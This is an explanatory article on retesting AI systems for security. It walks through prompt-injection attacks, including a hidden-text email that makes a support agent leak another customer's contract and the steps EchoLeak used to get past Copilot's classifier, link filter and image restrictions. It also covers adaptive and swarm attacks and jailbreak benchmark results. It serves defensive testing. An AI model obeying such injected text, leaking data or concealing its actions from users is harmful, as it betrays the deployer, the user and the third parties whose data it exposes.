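# Ongoing security assessment of AI systems: retesting as models and attacks change, and when to use outside specialists

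## What is being tested, and why prompt injection has no permanent fix

In a security assessment of an AI system, testers inspect and attack the system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether an outsider could make it leak data or take harmful actions. Ongoing assessment repeats this work after the system goes into use, because attackers invent new methods and the model, its tools and its data keep changing. Most of these systems contain a large language model, a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains and serves the model, and the deployer builds it into a product or workplace system.

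An assessment has to cover the whole system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes in that system the model, prompts, search components, stored memory, tool connections and human operators. The survey notes that the same hostile sentence can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A provider's test results for a model therefore cover only part of what a deployer needs to assess.

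Much of the testing concerns prompt injection: text placed in what an AI system reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

### An injected email, step by step

Suppose a company runs its customer-service mailbox with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools. The agent can read incoming mail, search customer files and send replies. The company is the deployer and rents the model from a provider.

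An attacker writes to the mailbox, posing as a customer with a late delivery. Further down the email, in white text on a white background, the attacker claims that company policy on delivery complaints requires the reply to include the current contract of a different customer, Northgate Ltd.

The company's software combines the email with the company's standing instructions for the agent and passes the text to the model. The model produces a request to search the files for Northgate's contract, and the search tool carries it out because the agent's account is allowed to open every customer file. The software adds the contract to the prompt, and the model produces a polite reply about the delivery with the contract attached. The mail server sends the reply to the attacker. No employee has seen any of this, and the log shows an ordinary search and reply.

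This injection is indirect because it arrived in outside content. The attacker had no account with the company and typed nothing into the agent. Criminals have begun to try this method. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

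### Instructions and data in one stream

The search tool, the file store and the mail server in the example all worked as intended. The weakness is in how a language model processes text. The company's instructions and the attacker's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December 2025.

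His title refers to SQL injection, an older website weakness in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can fully prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Researchers try to detect injections, to train models to give the developer's instructions priority, and to mark which passages are data. David C argues that all of these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction built in.

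He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so a company can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. A language model may be unsuitable for a use that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

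Two weeks later, OpenAI took much the same position on the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering, and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It demonstrates the problem with an exploit that OpenAI's own automated attacker found. A malicious email in the user's inbox contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the resignation letter.

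Neither statement proves that a permanent fix is impossible. David C writes about current models, and a different design might one day separate instructions from data. OpenAI also expects to reduce the real-world risk materially, though it offers no guarantee. Still, a provider would have strong commercial reasons to announce a cure if it had one, so its agreement with a government agency is some evidence that the problem will persist. Anyone planning a test programme should assume that the weakness will remain after any single fix.

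### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user and the target is the provider's rules, whereas in the email example the attacker is an outsider and the victims are the company and Northgate. The categories overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak can be one goal of a prompt injection, alongside data theft and tool misuse.

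Good results on jailbreak tests are poor evidence that a model resists prompt injection. Mailing a contract to a customer can be a legitimate part of the agent's work, so nothing about the act itself would trigger a refusal. A model that refuses every request for weapon instructions may still send Northgate's file.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats the employee can open and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

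The attacker sends the employee an email that touches on many office topics, so that Copilot's search will retrieve it for many different questions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something at work, the email enters the prompt together with internal material. The email contains instructions for the model to write the most sensitive item in that material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address and the secret in it to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

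Microsoft had placed safeguards along this route, and the researchers got past each one:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The browser page accepted images only from approved domains. One of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.
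- Copilot normally names the sources of its answers. The email contained an instruction not to refer to it.

*EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. In the official vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of data integrity, and the database's score includes neither. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation.

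EchoLeak is thus good evidence that an indirect injection can defeat several safeguards in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed. Aim Security, whose account Reddy and Gujral rely on for the steps of the attack, also had its own guardrails to sell.

Related flaws came before and after this case. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In that attack, too, a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox, but the data left only if the employee clicked a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers could miss the theft. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025. Microsoft's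 *CVE-2026-42824* covers another information disclosure flaw in Copilot, which has already been mitigated. Microsoft classifies it as command injection, a category that includes more than prompt injection.

### The layers of defence and who controls them

No single measure removes the weakness, so companies combine several. One is training, which the model's provider controls. The provider can train the model to ignore instructions that appear in emails and web pages. A company that deploys the model benefits from this training but cannot inspect or adjust it, so its main choice is which model to use.

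Guardrails are filters and classifiers outside the main model that check inputs, outputs or actions. A provider may run them as part of its service, and a deployer may buy or build more. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword an attack, and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. The deployer's software can also mark outside text as data when it assembles the prompt. David C expects this to make attacks harder but not to prevent them.

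A deployer that builds its own system is responsible for its permissions, which limit the damage even when the model follows the attacker. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He cites a rule from an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's text. In the email example, ordinary code outside the model could verify the sender and open only that sender's file. If the model then followed the hidden passage and searched for Northgate's contract, the search would return nothing.

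Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The email agent needs all three to do its job, so the company can narrow each one but can hardly remove any. The permission layer gives firmer protection than a classifier, but it usually makes the agent less useful.

Official advice has moved in the same direction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand recommend giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, using temporary credentials, and never allowing agents unrestricted access to sensitive data. In August 2026 the NCSC again urged tight access controls, human oversight and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), according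 to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

Human confirmation means a person approves an action before it takes effect. The deployer decides which actions need approval, though a provider may build the step into its own product. OpenAI, for instance, designs its agents to ask before they complete a purchase or send an email. At the company in the example, an employee could check every reply that carries an attachment. That would probably have caught Northgate's contract if the employee had opened the attachment rather than approving the reply out of habit after checking many others. Confirmation also covers only the actions that someone thought to list. In EchoLeak, data leaked when an image loaded, and nobody would have thought to require approval for that.

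The deployer loses much of this control when it buys a finished product. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak. Customers depended on Microsoft for the model's safeguards, the filters and the design of the permissions. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, which would give customers back part of the permission layer.

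### Attack success rate

Testers usually express the strength of these defences as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempts

The formula's result depends heavily on what the tester puts into it. In an invented test of the email agent, the testers write 100 malicious emails and send each one five times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. In 60 of the 500 attempts, the agent searches for the wrong customer's file. In 20 of those, it then tries to send a reply with the file attached. A guardrail blocks 15 of these replies, and the other 5 carry files out of the company, each in response to a different email.

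| Rule for counting success | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches for the wrong file | 60 ÷ 500 | 12% |
| The agent attempts to send the file | 20 ÷ 500 | 4% |
| The file leaves the company | 5 ÷ 500 | 1% |
| An email gets a file out at least once in five tries | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |

All of these figures are correct. A supplier could advertise the 1% and a critic could quote the 12% from the same afternoon's work.

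The number of attempts matters just as much outside the test. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1% and an attacker sends 100 emails, that chance is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one email will tend to block near copies, which lowers the chance of success, but an attacker who revises the email after each failure (an adaptive attack) may do better than the formula suggests. In either case, a 1% success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can send more emails for free.

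The choice of attacks can determine a test's result. Reddy and Gujral observe that Microsoft's classifier would have flagged a crude email that told Copilot to ignore its previous instructions. A test set full of such emails could have produced an attack success rate near zero for a product that EchoLeak could still defeat. A success rate is informative only together with the attack set, the number of attempts per case and the rule for success, and two rates are comparable only if all three match.

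### Kinds of assessment

Suppliers and managers often use the names of different assessments interchangeably, although they answer different questions.

- An automated scan is a run of a tool that sends a large stock of known attacks to the system and flags suspicious responses.
- A regression suite is a stored set of tests that the organisation reruns after each change, to see whether something that worked has stopped working.
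- In a red-team exercise, people with permission pursue an attacker's goal, such as getting a customer file out of the company, and devise new attacks as they go.
- In a penetration test, testers look for exploitable flaws within an agreed scope and period, often including the logins, servers and network connections around the model.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws under published rules.
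- An audit is a comparison of the system, and of the organisation's records and procedures, with a written standard such as ETSI EN 304 223, the European standard for the security of AI systems, and it may involve no attack at all.

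## How new attacks defeat defences that passed their tests

To show that a defence works, developers usually run a static test, which replays a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can do very well on this test and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups got past most of the defences they tried, all of which had good static results, by using attacks that were adjusted after each failure.

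### From a fixed list to an adaptive attack

Many static tests use AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. One of its standard attacks is a template that presents the attacker's request as an important instruction. Developers can download these attacks and adjust a defence until it stops them. A low attack success rate then shows only that the defence stops those particular attacks.

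A defence can pass a test without stopping any attacks if the model already resists them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the static attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no added defence. With the same attack, any filter added to the model, even one that did nothing, would show a success rate near zero.

An adaptive attack has no fixed list. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe it as a loop. The attacker proposes an injection, observes and scores the response, selects the most promising attempts and revises them for the next round. Against the customer-service agent of the previous section, an invented attack might go like this:

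1. The email orders the agent to attach Northgate's contract. The agent ignores the order and answers the question about the delivery. The attacker scores this 1 out of 10.
2. The attacker rewrites the order as a company policy on complaints. The agent searches for Northgate's file but doesn't attach it, which earns a 6.
3. The attacker keeps the policy and adds that a complaint stays open until the reply includes the contract. The agent sends the file.

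The intermediate score matters because an attacker who recorded only success or failure would have discarded the second email along with the first. In the automated version that Nasr and colleagues built, one language model writes new injections, eight at a time, and another scores the agent's reaction from 1 to 10. The attack on a scenario ends after 800 failed attempts.

### Twelve defences attacked again

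Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tried this approach on 12 defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a text would bring the model closer to the output the attacker wants. It needs access to those numbers, and the researchers found it unreliable and ran it against only one defence.
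- In a reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes attacks and receives a score for each one. Training then adjusts that model so that it writes more texts like the high-scoring ones.
- The search attack is the automated loop described above, in which the attacking model itself stays the same and only the texts change.
- For the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

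For each defence the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. The table gives the results of the automated ones.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% to 94% for the others |
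| A check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the researchers used each defence's original test set-up, and the set-ups differed. For example, RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

An attacker who knows how a defence works can exploit its design. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on one model without any knowledge of the method. When the researchers gave the attacking model a description of MELON, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to ignore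 them if its task was to summarise. The agent then made the injected tool call only in the first run, which raised no alarm, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Filters failed because some injections read like genuine office messages. One that got past the Protect AI filter was a note saying company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a tracking file. A filter strict enough to block every such message would also block many genuine ones, making the agent useless for office work.

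### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching in detail

Spotlighting is one way of marking outside text, as described in the previous section. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the request comes last in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on the two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The full results, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and four underlying models, are more complicated. Each cell shows the static rate followed by the adaptive rate.

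| Underlying model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Its attack success rate was only 5% even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly improved even the static result. GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the headline adaptive result. The static attack never succeeded against it, and Spotlighting seems to have reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

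Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help when the attacker's step appears to be part of fulfilling that request. In one successful injection, the text claimed that the workspace needed a one-time validation before the agent could continue, and the validation consisted of inviting an outsider to the company's Slack. When the search succeeded against these two defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 14 attempts.

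Nasr and colleagues did not test defences such as CaMeL, in which software fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text, so an injection can't add a step. They skipped these because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios, though they point out that such systems suit a limited set of tasks. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that depend on a model's judgement, but much weaker evidence against the permission layer described in the previous section. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence in which the model had to protect itself, while a check on the output in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker in that study was trying to extract secrets planted in the system, which ordinary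 code can presumably recognise more easily than the wrong customer's contract.

Other groups have found the same gap between static and adaptive results. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already bypassed eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), static attacks had low success rates against defences including PIGuard and MELON, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time on a small model.

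Newer defences do better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method that kept the average success rate of standard, static AgentDojo attacks below 0.5%. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios that the researchers had picked for their difficulty. That is far below 95%, but many times the rate for static attacks.

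### Separating learning from extra attempts

An adaptive attacker gets many attempts, while a static test often allows only one, so some of the difference in results could be luck. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this.

The researchers wrote 21 scenarios and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro play both attacker and defender, in every combination. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses, while the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, like an email agent that handles each message separately.

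| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have passed two of these models with a perfect score. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs. (In the version for the conference, Jain and colleagues gave somewhat higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, which they later revised.)

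To test whether learning made the difference, they used three of the scenarios to compare attackers that could see their history with attackers that could not. Both kinds had 15 attempts per contest. The attackers with history won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none. The sample is small, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide, so in these scenarios at least, repeated attempts did not help attackers that could not learn from them.

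Attackers also benefit when an agent doesn't remember earlier emails, because they can start afresh with each one. In a separate comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender forgot each round and 17 of 54 when it remembered.

The averages also hid large differences between tasks. Opus revealed a session password in 9 of 15 contests, against 1 of 15 for each of the other models, but it never accepted a forged reviewer score that Gemini accepted in 8 of 15. Larger repeat runs confirmed both patterns. A deployer whose agent handles passwords would therefore learn little from the overall ranking. The benchmark was limited to five contests per pairing in each scenario, and the models produced text in a set format instead of operating real tools.

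Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single-prompt attacks and with attacks over longer conversations. The attacker was the user, so the results concern something closer to jailbreaks. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations. Three of Amazon's Nova models were more vulnerable to single prompts. On Nova Micro, single prompts worked 64.9% of the time and conversations 30.9%, so a conversational test can't simply replace a single-prompt one.

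### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public body of evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. In one scenario, an assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

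Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants succeeded in 13 against Opus and in all 37 against Gemini.

The total number of successful attacks on each model grew in a roughly straight line with the number of attempts. At a steady success rate of 0.5%, another 1,000 attempts would produce about five more successes. If the participants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses, successes would have become rarer as the competition went on. The steady growth doesn't show that people kept discovering new kinds of attack, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted reworded copies of a successful attack again. For some models the line became steeper partway through, possibly because someone had found a strategy that worked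 and reused it.

#### Transfer between models

The organisers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models to see whether an attack found on one would work on another. Success depended heavily on which model the attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

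Jain and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they replayed successful attack sequences from their own contests. The sequences worked again on the same model 67% of the time, and on a different model 12% of the time. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

A tester who collects attacks on a cheap, weak model and replays them on a strong one is therefore likely to overestimate the strong model's security. Attacks that work on the strongest model are more valuable to testers and criminals, and some need little adaptation. One participant in the Arena succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models by telling the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, using 63 nearly identical versions of one template.

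#### Conditions that favoured the attacker

Participants could read the conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess both. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their guardrails, and most of the models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

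That goes too far in one respect, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a better attacker can exceed them. For example, Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of new scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the Arena.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

The models in that first competition are now old, but the organisers have run it repeatedly since. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty that targets agents in the software companies ship them in, which should address some of the complaints about artificial conditions.

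Results for newer models on related tests vary widely. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, from which the previous section's formula for independent attempts would predict about 38% within 15. Gray Swan opened a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks were enough to defeat Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI developers, but states that it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings (Gray Swan, 2026).

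*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether the best models have nearly solved prompt injection, the Google DeepMind researchers built a stronger attacker and used it on their own company's models. The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a list of the best injections so far and had 320 attempts between them. In 100 simulated scenarios, the swarm had to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

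When Gemini 4 Argon powered the swarm, attacks on that same model succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. The other six target models did much worse. The swarm's attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 scenarios, and against the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 99 each.

Comparing attackers matters even more for anyone who relies on an old test result. When older Gemini models powered the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack, or nearly every one, within 150 attempts. The same Gemini 3.8 Flash model resisted 76% of the time against the weakest of these attackers and 34% against the strongest. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly, leave it unchanged and still be far more exposed once a better attacking model came out.

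The test behind these numbers made attacks easier in two ways. The tool calls were harmless, so the target had less reason to refuse than if it had been asked to steal data, and the researchers switched off Google's additional safeguards. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those safeguards running, a version of the swarm beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. An earlier public attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80.

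An adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacker is weak. In *RAISED* (2026), the developers ran an adaptive attack on their new defence, and it failed because it never received a useful signal to learn from. They therefore did not report the result as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to static attacks.

### How far laboratory attacks reflect everyday risk

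One view is that a 95% success rate in the laboratory greatly exaggerates the danger to an ordinary business, because few criminals will use 16 cooperating agents to attack one company's complaints mailbox. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and say they aren't measuring how hard a defence is to break. Their attackers also got feedback that most criminals lack, such as a filter's confidence score or a live view of the agent's reasoning. Someone who emails a company may see only the reply, and the attackers in Jain and colleagues' comparison had no success without feedback. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts on one assistant all failed.

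This is right about frequency. No figure in this section gives the probability that a company will suffer a successful injection next year, and estimating that would require incident reports and logs. The adaptive tests instead measure how strong an attack a defence can withstand. Willison similarly replies that the 6,000 failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail, and he still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

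Real attackers can also work under conditions similar to those in the laboratory. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search against a defended model took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence. A criminal can rent the same model that a company uses, practise on it in private and send only the finished email. Once one person has found a template that works, others can copy it without any skill.

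Static test results still have limited use, because many attackers copy and paste known attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. For the company with the email agent, a filter that stops known injections will probably reduce incidents. But the company should use the result of the adaptive test to decide whether the agent may open every customer's file.

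## How model and system updates change what a defence stops

A defence can stop working even when attackers have learned nothing new, because the system around it has changed. Four kinds of change can do this:

- A new model version is a successor that the provider releases under a new name or number. The deployer usually chooses when to switch, at least until the provider withdraws the old version.
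- A silent update is a change to a hosted model, or to the servers that run it, without a new version name.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a model on the deployer's own examples, such as past replies to customers.
- A system change leaves the model alone and alters its standing instructions, tools, permissions or searchable documents.

### A new model behind old defences

Suppose the company with the email agent has adjusted its defences to its old model. The standing instructions allow attachments only when the customer's case requires them. The old model applies this narrowly and attaches only the sender's own invoices. The company also runs a filter that blocks any reply whose text names a customer other than the sender. This works because the old model always describes its attachments in the reply, as in "I enclose the contract for Northgate Ltd".

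The provider releases a better model, and the company switches to it without changing anything else. The new model infers exceptions more readily. When the attacker claims by email that company policy on complaints requires Northgate's contract, the model treats this as a case that requires an attachment. It also writes shorter replies, such as "Please find the document attached", which the filter lets through because it finds no customer's name. Both the prompt and the filter depended on how the old model behaved.

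This example is invented, but developers do adjust their products to each model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how its engineers prepared Claude Code, a programming agent, for Opus 4.7. That model tends to write at length, so after several weeks of testing showed no harm, they added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words in most cases. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Its engineers now have guidance to apply model-specific changes only to the model they target. The evaluations measured the quality of the work, not its security, but they show that weeks of testing can miss the harm from a small prompt change.

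A guardrail's benefit can also depend on the model it protects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In a coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. Against another model, Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, though that rise may be chance. A deployer that switched from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 could not have assumed that the probes would still stop 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

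### Three Anthropic models and 7,826 harmful requests

The newer model itself can also be easier to attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newest, Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, and a scoring model flagged answers that seemed harmful. Five models, each from a different vendor, then judged each flagged answer, which counted as a jailbreak only if at least four called it harmful.

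All three models were tested with two attack methods. Tree search is an adaptive attack that develops several versions of a request at once and drops the weakest. A persuasion attack rewrites the request once, for example by claiming authority or setting up a hypothetical case, and gets no feedback. Each method made one attempt per request, for a total of 15,652 attempts on each model.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
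|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received an answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was about twice as resistant as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less resistant than either. Fable 5.1 gave 856 more harmful answers than Fable 5, and persuasion accounts for 564 of them. It gave 380 more than Opus 4.8, and persuasion accounts for 362 of those.

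The last two rows help explain this. Fable 5 often gave no answer, and an empty answer can't be harmful. When Franco counted only the attempts that received an answer, tree search worked almost as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's advantage there came mostly from answering less often. The same correction hardly changed the persuasion results. Fable 5.1 was much more likely to accept a harmful request that came with a plausible professional purpose, such as a compliance team modelling a fraud.

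The update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 didn't weaken every defence. Tree search on child-safety requests succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Over the same update, the success rate of persuasion on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. A single average would have hidden both changes. A test made up of old tricks might have missed them too: encodings, ciphers and stock role-play prompts succeeded in only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. (Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1.)

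#### How far the comparison holds

The ranking of the two weaker models depends on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges are enough, but Fable 5.1 does worst if three or more must agree. Fable 5 was the most resistant whatever the number required.

A bigger problem is that the attacker changed along with the target. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model. The newer model also scored its own tree searches, whereas a separate model had scored them in the earlier round. A better attacker may therefore explain some of the rise.

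Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain the whole change, because it should have helped the persuasion attack and the search about equally and should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. The child-safety point is persuasive, but the claim about equal help is doubtful. A persuasion attack gets only one try, so the attacker's writing may matter more than in a search, where feedback can correct a poor start. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this and defends only the direction of the change, not its size.

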